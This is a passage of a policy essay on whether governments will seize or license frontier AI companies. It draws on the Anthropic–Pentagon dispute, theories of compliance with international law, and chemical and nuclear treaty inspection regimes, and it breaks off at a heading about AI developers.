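The most obvious difference between a firm and a rising state is that the firm has no territory or army and is subject to the state's own courts. The state can therefore make a firm switch off its most powerful technology, which a rising state would not do on a rival's orders. In June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, because of a reported way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disagreed but complied, which required switching both models off for every customer. It sent senior staff to Washington and trained a new filter to block the behaviour in the report, and the government lifted the order on 30 June.

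Thompson could fairly reply that Anthropic obeyed because the government has guns. When he discussed the article in March on TBPN, a live technology talk show, he said he pays his taxes for the same reason. But if so, the state's bargaining power over companies starts very high. For p2 to fall to 0.3, a company would have to become able to defy the police and the courts, or so useful that the government dared not enforce its orders. A company could become that useful long before it could defy the police and the courts.

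Competition makes a state less likely to take even a decisive technology out of private firms' control, because a government with several suppliers can replace one that refuses its demands. *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (Schneier on Security, 2026) summed up the Pentagon's change of supplier as "OpenAI is in and Anthropic is out".

Smith's picture of several warlords is a serious objection to relying on competition. Competition protects the government as a customer, but switching suppliers doesn't restore the state's authority if every supplier controls something stronger than the army. Rivals might still check one another, and the state could side with some against the rest, but it would be bargaining with the firms instead of governing them. Competition is therefore a good answer to the argument while AI models are only very useful, but a much weaker one if they become as powerful as Smith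 expects.

The cost of AI also weakens the government's position. Thompson told TBPN about Bob Noyce, a founder of the chipmaker Intel, who was happy to sell chips to the government but refused to design them for it. Government orders were guaranteed but small, and Noyce needed the largest possible market to pay for designs and equipment. Thompson thinks AI companies face the same problem on a far larger scale. The industry's capital spending is approaching a trillion dollars a year, while government contracts bring in single-digit billions. The government therefore has little influence as a buyer and must rely on its powers as a sovereign. In a later article summary, Thompson wrote that Anthropic's fast-growing business revenue made a compromise with the government more important.

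### What a seizure would cost

A government that seized an AI company would get its buildings, computers and model weights, but it might not keep the people who make the next model. Thompson thought that most people in the industry sided with Anthropic, and that OpenAI, by working with the Pentagon, was closer to the public's view than to that of the staff it needs to hire. Staff have got their way before. Google withdrew from Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone images, after its employees objected, though it later returned to military work.

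Losing staff also undermines the model's assumption that seizure gives the state a lasting advantage. Suppose that researchers leave and the captured AI model goes out of date, so the state gets 0.5 in the later period instead of 0.95. In the first case, the value of seizing falls from 1.605 to 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.2, and the bargain at 1.27 becomes the better choice. This is a realistic worry. *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who wrote that the problem was the general growth in AI capabilities and not any one model. By the end of June a Chinese company, 360, had reportedly presented a tool that it said could compete with Mythos.

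Forcing a private firm to cooperate can also hurt the government politically. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* suggests that the Pentagon hesitated to use the Defense Production Act because forcing Anthropic to work for it would look authoritarian and might lead Congress to question the law. The post argues that officials should face political consequences if they want to force unwilling scientists to build mass surveillance. Coercion also affects companies outside the dispute. Dean Ball, quoted in Noahpinion, argued that anyone who does business with the government would now face the same threat as Anthropic. Investors and suppliers who take that threat seriously will ask for better terms or stay away.

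These drawbacks are real but may not be decisive. A government that believed it was about to lose control of something like a nuclear arsenal would accept a great deal of bad publicity. Some staff might also stay because they were patriotic or had nowhere else to work on the best models.

### Why a licence can do what a treaty cannot

Rising states can't make credible promises because no higher authority can enforce their agreements, but a state can enforce the promises a firm makes. It can license an AI company on condition that the company lets officials test its models, keeps the weights where inspectors can reach them, or supplies the military on set terms. If the company breaks the conditions, a court can fine it or order it to stop, and the police can enforce the order.

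An effective licence keeps p2 close to p1. If both are 0.95, the best bargain is worth 1.855 to the state, while seizure would be worth only 1.805 even if the state lost nothing by it. The state would then have no reason to seize the firm, however powerful the technology.

The state has to write and enforce a licence while it can still make the company obey. Once a company can ignore a court order, a licence binds it no more than a treaty binds a state that has grown strong enough to break it. Officials also need to understand the models well enough to notice a breach, which is difficult when most of the experts work for the company. The argument from power therefore supports early, enforceable regulation much better than waiting and then seizing a company in a crisis.

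The simple model leaves out that the state has to make promises too. Ball notes that the Biden administration accepted Anthropic's restrictions, as did the Trump administration until it changed its mind. A company that expects the government to break agreements has a good reason to make itself independent, which is what the government fears. Courts that can hold the executive to its word reduce this danger. Thompson argues that law ultimately rests on force, and perhaps it does, but law also lets the stronger party make promises that the weaker one can believe.

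### Whether the government acted from this fear

Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who has long called for more oversight of AI, finds Thompson's general argument plausible but doubts that it explains what the Pentagon did. He argues that a government that had really concluded private companies were building something like nuclear weapons would deal with the whole industry, since looser contract terms would not make OpenAI or xAI less dangerous. It would also try to stop designs from leaking to China, ask Congress for new powers, and try to keep AI researchers on its side. In March 2026 he saw the government doing none of these things and only punishing one company over a contract.

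This is strong evidence about motive. A government can adopt the right policy for petty reasons, but then its conduct doesn't show that Thompson's mechanism was at work. The terms OpenAI got also fit his account poorly. As Thompson understood them in early March, the Pentagon would be bound only by the law, but OpenAI would remain free to stop its models from carrying out digital surveillance. He compared this to agreeing to a jailbreaking contest with the government. If he understood the terms correctly, the Pentagon punished one supplier for keeping contractual control over how its models were used, then hired another that kept technical control, which is harder to override.

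Thompson's two options also leave out the possibility that the buyer goes elsewhere, as buyers usually do when they disagree with a supplier. He acknowledged in the original article that one could see Anthropic's replacement by another supplier as the proper end of the dispute. Anthropic had already accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and had offered to help it switch. It is hard to see what more a subservient company would have had to do, except give up its right to refuse a sale. Yet Thompson told TBPN that he supports a private company's right to choose what it sells, and only wondered whether AI might be an exception.

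By the autumn the government had not destroyed Anthropic or removed Amodei, and parts of it were using the company's newest models. The June order fits Thompson's argument better than the supply-chain-risk designation, because the order concerned what a model could do rather than what a contract permitted. Even then, the government singled out one company and backed down within weeks, after a technical fix.

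### Prediction and approval

Thompson's critics mostly attacked him for taking the government's side. The journalist Nilay Patel called the central passage a "full-throated case for fascism". Gruber (2026), who quotes Patel, read the same passage as a case against rule by corporations. Thompson replied on TBPN that his piece was "not a normative article" and that he regretted not saying so in it. He said he had used "intolerable" to mean "intolerable to those with power". He thought Hegseth's designation was probably too broad, and wished he had not put all the responsibility on Anthropic, because it made him look like he was defending the White House. He would have liked Anthropic to sell to the government and Congress to pass a digital surveillance law.

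Birchtree had anticipated this defence and called the article "an argument dressed up as analysis". A writer who tells a company to face reality and offers it only submission or destruction is recommending submission. Wiblin likewise thinks that Thompson slides from predicting what powerful people will do to telling others to accept it.

The critics are right about the article but not about the core argument. Thompson ended with advice, writing that Anthropic "needs to align itself with that reality". In June, Stratechery summarised his view with a moral judgement, that the administration was very likely wrong about Fable but that this was ultimately Anthropic's responsibility. The argument's three premises and conclusion contain neither advice nor moral judgement, so a person can accept all four and still think that the state would be behaving badly.

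If the prediction is right, AI companies should plan for government intervention as they would for any other serious risk, and expect it to become more likely as their models improve. Legislators should settle the terms early, while a licence can still constrain the companies. The prediction doesn't imply that the state must own the companies, because the theoretical model behind it requires only that the state's power over them not collapse. It also doesn't show that any particular government demand is justified, or that the executive may make one without Congress.

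Thompson's prediction doesn't imply that a company should give in whenever the government threatens it. Whether a government gains from seizing a company depends partly on whether companies sue, judges rule against the government and staff threaten to leave. Anthropic's lawsuit in California removed the ban on its business with defence contractors, the measure that had threatened it most. If everyone took the prediction as a reason to submit, coercion would become easier and governments would use it more often.

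## Whether international law without an enforcer restrains states

In Stratechery, Ben Thompson starts his argument about AI companies from the claim that international law is "fake" because nobody can enforce it. If treaties do restrain states, a government has less need to control every decisive technology itself, because it can negotiate limits with its rivals.

### The sceptical case

In 1832, the English jurist John Austin made the classic case that international law is not properly law. *Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2011) sets out his reasoning. Austin thought a law was a general command, backed by a threat, from a sovereign, meaning someone whom most of a community habitually obeys and who habitually obeys nobody else. Nations have no common sovereign, so he considered the rules between them law "improperly so called", which states follow only for fear of provoking general hostility.

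The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart later showed that this theory would also rule out most law inside states. Domestic courts apply customs that nobody commanded, and legislators pass laws that bind themselves. The US Constitution limits everyone who holds power under it, so the United States has law but no sovereign in Austin's sense. Hathaway and Shapiro think a better version of the objection survives Hart's reply. It drops the sovereign and requires only that a legal system have its own officials who can use physical force against people who break the rules, and international law mostly lacks such officials.

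Other sceptics doubt that international law changes what states do, whether or not it counts as law. In *The Limits of International Law* (2005), Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner assume that states rationally pursue their own interests and have no preference for obeying the law. They conclude that customary international law has no influence of its own on how states behave. They also doubt that treaties can solve problems that require many states to hold back at once.

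Guzman (2006), in *The Promise of International Law*, accepts the premise of Goldsmith and Posner's *The Limits of International Law* that states are selfish and rational, but rejects its conclusion that international law does little to restrain them. He argues that the book assumes at the start that states feel no pull to comply, then sometimes presents this as a finding. He also argues that its six case studies are too few to support such sweeping claims, although one good counterexample could refute them, and he thinks world trade is one. In tariff negotiations, governments give one country more than they get back from it because they expect to gain from another, and any cut offered to one WTO member goes to all of them. This would make no sense if cooperation worked only between pairs of states.

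### Why states comply anyway

The American lawyer Louis Henkin wrote in the 1960s or 1970s that almost all nations keep almost all their obligations "almost all of the time", a line that international lawyers still quote.

Koh, a law professor at Yale, noted in 1997 that later research had largely confirmed this, but that scholars had mostly avoided asking why. They have offered several answers since the early 1990s, some of which apply to weapons much better than others.

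The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes thought states should manage compliance together. They argued that most breaches happen because a treaty is vague, a government lacks the staff or money to carry it out, or circumstances have changed. They recommended talking, helping struggling governments and making every state's conduct visible. They thought visibility would deter even deliberate cheats, who gain less if others are likely to find them out. Their account fits a poor country that files its pollution reports late, but a government hiding a bomb programme isn't breaking the rules for lack of technical assistance.

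Koh argues that states come to treat international rules as their own. Governments, courts and campaigners argue over what a rule means, and eventually it enters domestic law, where officials follow it as they follow other laws. Domestic institutions can then enforce a treaty that has no international enforcer. This presumably works best in countries whose courts can overrule the government, but the countries that most worry arms negotiators often lack such courts.

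In Guzman's account, international law can restrain states without changing what they want. In a review of his later book, *How International Law Works* (2008), the political scientist Alexander Thompson lists the three mechanisms behind this. When a state breaks a rule, others may stop keeping it too (reciprocity), punish the state (retaliation), or no longer trust it enough to make new agreements (reputation). Reputation applies most widely, because it can matter even when no one retaliates. But a state can have a good reputation on trade and a bad one on arms, and a government that thinks its survival is at stake will probably accept damage to its reputation.

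Hathaway and Shapiro argue that international law is enforced through what they call outcasting, which means shutting a rule-breaker out of the benefits of cooperation. Critics miss this, they argue, because they expect police. The World Trade Organization can authorise a member harmed by a breach to raise its own tariffs against the offender, though it cannot collect a fine. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, members can suspend a violator's right to trade in those chemicals. Medieval Iceland also had no police, and its law relied on private people to exclude outlaws.

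Excluding states that break international law has limits, which its proponents acknowledge. It works only if there are benefits to withdraw, so it had little effect on Burma, which had already cut itself off from most of the world. It also favours strong states. Antigua won a WTO case against the United States over internet gambling, and an arbitrator allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. By 2011 it had not done so, probably in part because more than half its imports came from the United States. Finally, a state may accept exclusion rather than comply. How often exclusion works is unclear. Demena and van Bergeijk (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions*, combined 37 studies and noted that almost four decades of research had produced no consensus on what makes sanctions succeed.

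### Whether high compliance means much

All these theories try to explain why compliance is high. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied that we may learn very little from high compliance. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut its orchestras' rehearsals. She counts the wrong notes at fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a rival district that made no cuts, finds about equally few, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose what they sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break.

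The important measure is therefore a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties make cheating more tempting, so they need heavier punishment. Downs and his co-authors illustrate this with a model of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without a treaty. The threat of losing the other side's cooperation for two periods is enough to support a 5 percent cut. Even permanent punishment supports a cut of only about 37 percent, because with a deeper cut a country gains more by cheating today than it loses later.

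Many arms treaties look shallow by this standard. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the number the two sides already had or were building. The second, in 1979, would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. The agreements at the end of the Cold War were much deeper. START, for example, cut the warheads it covered by about 40 percent. Downs and colleagues admit that these later agreements fit their theory poorly, but note that the Soviet Union was changing so much that it might have disarmed anyway.

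The deep treaty with the worst record was the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships. Japan broke it systematically and often in secret. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser were each 20 percent heavier than announced, and two American aircraft carriers exceeded the basic limit. Vague drafting can hardly explain a 20 percent excess. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington still avoids acting on an opponent's breaches because it wants to protect the negotiating process (NIPP 2026).

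The selection argument is persuasive, but it shows only that compliance rates are poor evidence, not that treaties have no effect. Even a shallow treaty can help if it stops two rivals from each building more out of fear of what the other might do. It is also hard to know what would have happened without a treaty. Hathaway and Shapiro, for example, use the Montreal Protocol as a model of enforcement by exclusion, whereas Downs and colleagues cite research suggesting that it mostly recorded cuts that polluters were already willing to make.

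### What the statistics show

One way around this problem is to measure whether treaties achieve their aims instead of whether states obey them. Steven Hoffman and colleagues did this in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a 2022 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They searched 11 databases and reviewed 24,096 records, as Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, according to co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

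Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that treaties on trade and finance generally did what their makers intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect in the intended direction. Poirier and Hoffman also compared complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement in the treaties outside trade and finance. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was associated with better results. They conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without similar enforcement.

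This supports part of the sceptics' case and counts against the Chayeses, who relied heavily on transparency. But it doesn't support Ben Thompson's view that enforcement requires a power above states, because the mechanisms in the study are mostly the kind of exclusion that Hathaway and Shapiro describe, which states can agree to. Trade treaties also worked with or without an enforcement mechanism, perhaps because a country that closes its market can expect others to close theirs.

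The study is a weaker guide to weapons treaties than its title suggests. It covered only treaties among three or more countries, which leaves out the American-Soviet agreements. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that a treaty may show no measurable effect because nobody has studied it well enough. States may also accept enforcement clauses mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, in which case adding such a clause to another treaty would achieve less.

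### Why inspection can be dangerous

Enforcement also depends on detecting cheating, which inspections can help with. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that even a state with nothing to hide might refuse them, because inspectors looking for banned weapons may also learn where its legal weapons are, how good they are and how to destroy them. An agreement therefore needs enough inspection to reveal cheating but not so much that the inspected state becomes easier to attack, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

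Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. If the watcher relies on spies and satellites alone, an agreement can hold only if

d[s + t(1 − s)]R ≥ d·s·G − k

The terms, with the letters simplified, are:

- **d** is the weight the states put on the future, as in the model of seizing a firm.
- **s** is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds.
- **t** is the chance that the watcher detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
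- **R** is the reward available for compliance, which comes from what both sides save by avoiding an arms race or war.
- **G** is what the cheat gains by becoming armed, compared with being caught and punished.
- **k** is the cost of the attempt.

The left side is the reward the state expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain. Suppose d is 0.9, s is 0.1, R is 1, G is 5 and k is 0.1. The expected gain is then 0.35. If spies and satellites would detect an attempt 20 percent of the time, the expected loss is 0.25, so the state cheats and the agreement fails. If inspectors raise the chance of detection to 60 percent, the expected loss rises to 0.58 and the state has a reason to comply.

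The inspecting state also has to keep the agreement. If inspections have a 60 percent chance of detecting cheating, the other state needs about 0.61 of the reward to stay honest, which leaves 0.39 for the inspecting state. If what the inspectors learn raises the value of an attack to the inspecting state by more than 0.39, that state does better to attack. The inspected state can foresee this and will keep the inspectors out, even if it has no banned weapons.

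Coe and Vaynman think this happened in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The obstruction made it look guilty and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France refused arms limits without inspections. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could count from outside. Arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

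Coe and Vaynman call the naval treaty's limits on large warships the most successful agreement of the period, because spies could verify them reliably. This is somewhat at odds with the record of violations. Both accounts may be partly right, since a spy can count battleships in a dockyard more easily than weigh a cruiser. This suggests that outside monitoring works better for some limits than others, even within one treaty.

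Monitoring can also stop. In February 2023, Russia suspended its part in the transparency measures of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that three other agreements, on medium-range missiles, observation flights and conventional forces in Europe, had already collapsed. But Vaynman's later book, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, argues that uncertainty from a change of leaders or social unrest can make rivals more willing to agree.

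Technologies with civilian uses are even harder to limit. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that states want to restrain the military use without losing the civilian one. Inspecting AI could involve a severe trade-off, because an inspector with enough access to a model's weights to test it thoroughly might also be able to copy them, and the copy would be as useful as the original.

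### Chemical weapons, North Korea and Iran

The elimination of declared chemical weapons is probably the best case for disarmament by treaty. After the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, eight countries declared stockpiles totalling more than 72,000 tonnes and destroyed them while inspectors watched. The United States was the last to finish, in Kentucky in July 2023.

Conditions were favourable because chemical weapons were dangerous to store and of limited use against a modern army, and Congress had already ordered the American military in 1985 to destroy most of its ageing stock. Downs and colleagues would predict this pattern, although the United States was also paying for a new generation of chemical shells at the time, and the convention ruled those out. Inspectors who watch old shells being burned also learn little about a country's other forces. The convention lets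 any member demand a more intrusive inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

Governments can also leave weapons out of the stockpiles they declare. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later found that its forces had used sarin, a nerve agent, again in 2017. The convention worked well for governments willing to disarm, but much less well for Syria.

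North Korea had far more to gain from cheating. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, in 1985. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) arrived in 1992 and found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had admitted. They asked to visit two more sites. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military, and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty.

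North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) after talks with the United States, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and new reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, when American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its final withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. The NPT allows a member to leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, so lawyers still argue over whether the exit was valid.

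The inspectors in North Korea did their job in 1992, but the response failed, a problem the strategist Fred Iklé had described in 1961 in *After Detection—What?* An attack risked a terrible war in the South, and sanctions had limited force against a country that traded little and bordered China. The UN has imposed sanctions since 2006, but North Korea has kept its weapons. Inspections may be no easier to arrange now that it has them. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, observes that monitoring is harder to combine with security when nuclear forces are small, presumably because an enemy who locates a small arsenal may be able to destroy all of it.

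Iran's record is more mixed. Under a 2015 agreement with the United States and five other powers, it shipped out most of its enriched uranium, limited further enrichment and accepted unusually close inspection in return for sanctions relief. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. The United States left the agreement anyway in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade.

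By June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The IAEA's board declared on 12 June that Iran was breaching its duties to the inspectors. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iranian officials accused the IAEA of helping the attackers. Fair or not, the accusation reflects the fear that Coe and Vaynman describe. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency under a law that made the inspectors' return conditional on the safety of its nuclear sites and scientists. The agency could no longer say for certain where the enriched uranium was.

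The 2015 agreement with Iran also provided that if one participant complained of a violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto therefore could not protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure, and the sanctions returned in September 2025. Russia and China refused to recognise them, which weakened their effect. By the start of March 2026 the United States was bombing Iran again.

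Thompson took the bombing as proof that force decides who is right. The American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 supports him, because nothing could make the strongest party keep a bargain that the other side was keeping. But while the agreement held, inspection let outsiders know how much enriched uranium Iran had and where it was kept, which bombing did not do. Critics could fairly answer that some of the agreement's most important limits would have expired within 10 to 15 years, and that Iran might have waited for that.

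The record as a whole suggests that international law does restrain states, but less than Henkin's optimism implies. Treaties restrain states when the weapon is not worth much to them, when others can check their compliance without endangering them, or when they would lose a lot by being shut out. A technology that decides the balance of power probably fails the first condition, and AI may also fail the second. A government would therefore be unwise to rely on treaties alone to keep such a technology from its rivals.

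### From weak treaties to control of firms

The weakness of international law affects a state's dealings with other states. A state's own companies are subject to domestic law, which courts and police enforce, so the weakness of international law does not imply that a government must take strategically decisive technologies away from them.

Thompson's article relies on this difference. A few paragraphs after dismissing international law, he noted that Hegseth's announcement seemed to go beyond what American law allowed, so Amazon could probably go on hosting Claude for other customers. He treated a statute as a real limit on the Secretary of War. Yet no stronger army can make the American government obey its own courts, and Judge Lin had no troops. If law is fake whenever no superior power can enforce it, much of constitutional law is fake too, which is close to Hart's objection to Austin.

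The state can use force to make a company obey the law, but the company's protection against the state depends on officials continuing to obey judges, and in a severe enough crisis they might not. That gives companies, and perhaps citizens, a reason to fear governments, but it does not justify a government taking a company over.

A more careful version of Thompson's step works. If treaties can't stop a rival from building a decisive technology, a state needs to be sure of having it too, and of keeping its own version out of the rival's hands. This justifies some government control, such as guaranteed supply, security rules and export limits. Whether it justifies government ownership depends on whether the government or private firms would develop the technology faster and guard it better. A government that nationalised its best companies and then fell behind would be less safe than if it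 had left them alone.

Stronger international law would still subject companies to control. A government that promises to limit a technology is responsible for what happens in its country's private laboratories and factories, so it needs the power to inspect and stop them. American officials took this reasoning furthest in their 1946 plan to put dangerous nuclear plants under international ownership. Effective AI treaties might well increase the number of inspectors inside AI companies.

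## How treaties reach private firms through their governments

A government that signs an arms treaty usually makes promises about factories it doesn't own. To keep those promises, it has to pass laws that bind companies, collect information from them and let inspectors check it. This can take years. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but the Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999), which set out what American companies had to report and when they had to admit inspectors, didn't appear until the end of December 1999.

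### When a company's act counts as the state's

The UN's International Law Commission set out the general rules in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but international courts rely on them heavily. A state answers for its own organs, such as its army and ministries, and normally does not answer for private companies. The main exceptions are these:

- **Article 5** covers a company that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. If a railway company has police powers, its policing counts as the state's act, but its ticket sales do not.
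- **Article 8** covers people or companies that act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- **Article 11** covers private conduct that a state later adopts as its own. Militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, and Iran became responsible for the seizure itself once its leaders endorsed it and kept the hostages.

Lawyers argue most about how much control Article 8 requires. Nicaragua sued the United States for paying, training and arming the contras, rebels who were fighting its government. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for that support, but not for the contras' abuses in general. The United States would have been responsible for the abuses only if it had "effective control" of the operations in which they happened. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later applied a looser test to organised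 armed groups, but the International Court of Justice kept the effective control test.

A government's contract to buy software falls far short of effective control over the seller. If a soldier uses an AI model to choose a target, the choice is the state's act because the soldier belongs to a state organ, but an AI company's break-in to a foreign network on its own initiative is not. Nationalising the company would not necessarily change this. A tribunal that heard American claims against Iran did not hold Iran responsible for its state-owned oil company's seizure of property, because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to direct the seizure.

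On their own, these rules would give a government an incentive to avoid involvement with companies that do harm abroad. A separate duty of due diligence reduces that incentive.

### The duty to regulate

Due diligence means taking reasonable steps to stop private parties from causing a harm that the state has a duty to prevent. Iran had already broken the law before its leaders endorsed the embassy seizure, because it had failed to protect the building.

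The International Court of Justice applied the same reasoning to companies in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It held that states have a duty to regulate private emitters, and that a state that fails to do so commits a breach of its own, so nobody needs to attribute the company's conduct to it. The court thereby rejected some governments' argument that they could not be responsible for greenhouse gases that private companies emit. A state can be in breach before anyone proves damage, but a claim for compensation requires proof that the breach caused the loss. Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025) notes that the opinion did not give companies direct obligations under international law.

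The court's opinion is advisory, so it doesn't bind anyone. It concerned the climate, but its reasoning probably extends to other technologies because the court drew on older cases about embassies and river pollution. Under its standard, a government that writes sensible rules and enforces them is not in breach just because a company evades them.

A government can meet this duty without owning the companies, provided it knows what they are doing and can stop them.

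### Four regimes, none of which requires state ownership

Some agreements replace this general duty with specific demands.

| Regime | What a state must do about private operators | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty (1967), Article VI | Authorise and continually supervise them, and answer for their activities in space | No inspectorate |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), Article III | Accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, if it is a non-nuclear-weapon state | IAEA inspectors |
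| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Articles VI and VII | Outlaw forbidden activities, and declare plants above certain thresholds | Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) |
| UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) | Outlaw private acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and secure related materials | Reports to a UN committee |

The Outer Space Treaty has the strictest rule on responsibility. In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed that only states should be allowed to operate in space. The United States wanted companies to be allowed too, and the compromise was that they could operate there if their governments took responsibility for them. A state is responsible for its private space operators whether or not it controls them, so the effective control test doesn't matter. It must also pay for damage that a launch causes on the ground,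 even if nobody was at fault, so American law requires launch companies to carry insurance. A private satellite network that serves a foreign army, as Starlink has in Ukraine, still operates under licences from its home government.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, private power companies can run reactors, as they do in Japan. The government keeps accounts of the nuclear material they hold, and IAEA inspectors check the accounts against what is in the buildings. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states don't have to accept these safeguards, although all five have voluntarily opened some civilian sites to inspectors. An AI treaty with a similar exemption for the leading states would not cover most of the companies that matter.

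The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such exemption. Article VII, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article VII National Implementation Measures*, requires every member to ban people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids states to do. Members must make violations a crime, including those their citizens commit abroad. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* explains that Article VI requires each member to ensure that toxic chemicals within its jurisdiction are used only for peaceful purposes.

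Resolution 1540 binds every UN member without needing its signature, because the Security Council adopted it under its power to issue binding orders. The Council acted soon after investigators exposed the network of A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who had sold nuclear technology through private suppliers in several countries. The resolution has the widest reach of the four but little institutional support. The OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026) lists the help the OPCW gave in 2025 with carrying out the resolution. Most of it was training, such as a course for Caribbean customs officers and a workshop on chemical security laws in Central Asia.

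### One chemical plant, from declaration to inspection

Suppose a private British company makes 50 tonnes a year of a flame retardant that contains phosphorus. The product is not on any of the convention's lists of dangerous chemicals, but the convention also covers plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of ordinary organic chemicals, or more than 30 tonnes if the chemicals contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Nerve agents contain phosphorus, so a plant like this one has some of the equipment and skills needed to make them.

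The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires the company to report its production to a small office in a government ministry. This office, Britain's "National Authority" under the convention, gathers information from about 350 organisations a year through a secure database, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). It must send the national declaration to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year, and it sent the one for 2024 on 18 March 2025.

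The OPCW then chooses which plants to visit and notifies the government, which tells the company. For a plant of this kind, the American rules (Code of Federal Regulations, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 716*) set the notice period at 120 hours and limit the visit to 24 hours. Inspectors check that the plant's activities match its declaration, and above all that it is not making any of the most dangerous chemicals. They sometimes take samples, as they did at one British plant in 2025. A UK government guide for plant managers (2016) includes a template for the inspectors' preliminary findings. If something is wrong, the company deals with its own government. In the United States, the Commerce Department writes to the plant about what it must fix, such as an inaccurate declaration (Code of Federal Regulations, 2015).

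Most companies rarely see an inspector. Sixty-six British organisations declared ordinary organic chemicals in 2025, and the OPCW inspected three such sites. Over the past ten years it averaged four such inspections a year, so a typical plant could expect one about every 16 years. The convention also limits a country's yearly inspections of these sites to three plus 5 percent of its declared sites, or 20 if that is lower, according to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. For Britain, the limit is about six.

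The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 industry inspections across 39 countries in 2025. Of these, 130 were at plants making unlisted chemicals, and only 11 were at facilities handling the most dangerous chemicals. The OPCW planned 210 inspections for 2026, but the Director-General warned that travel costs and poor security might prevent it from completing them. India (2025) asked the other members to restore the usual pre-pandemic number of 241. The 2026 verification budget is about €33 million, and in the budget decision the OPCW (2025) called on 32 members to pay overdue contributions.

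With so few visits, inspectors can't prove that no plant is cheating, but the visits make cheating riskier and give each government a reason to keep its records in order. The system also depends on governments being honest. In March 2026, 19 of the 26 problems that the OPCW had found in Syria's declarations since 2014 were still unresolved.

The ban is much broader than the inspections. Five European governments concluded that someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with the toxin epibatidine. The Director-General confirmed that any toxic chemical used to kill is a chemical weapon, whether or not it is on a list. A poisoner needs far less than 30 tonnes, so thresholds are a poor way to find one, though they are better for finding preparations for war.

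### The missing links for an AI developer

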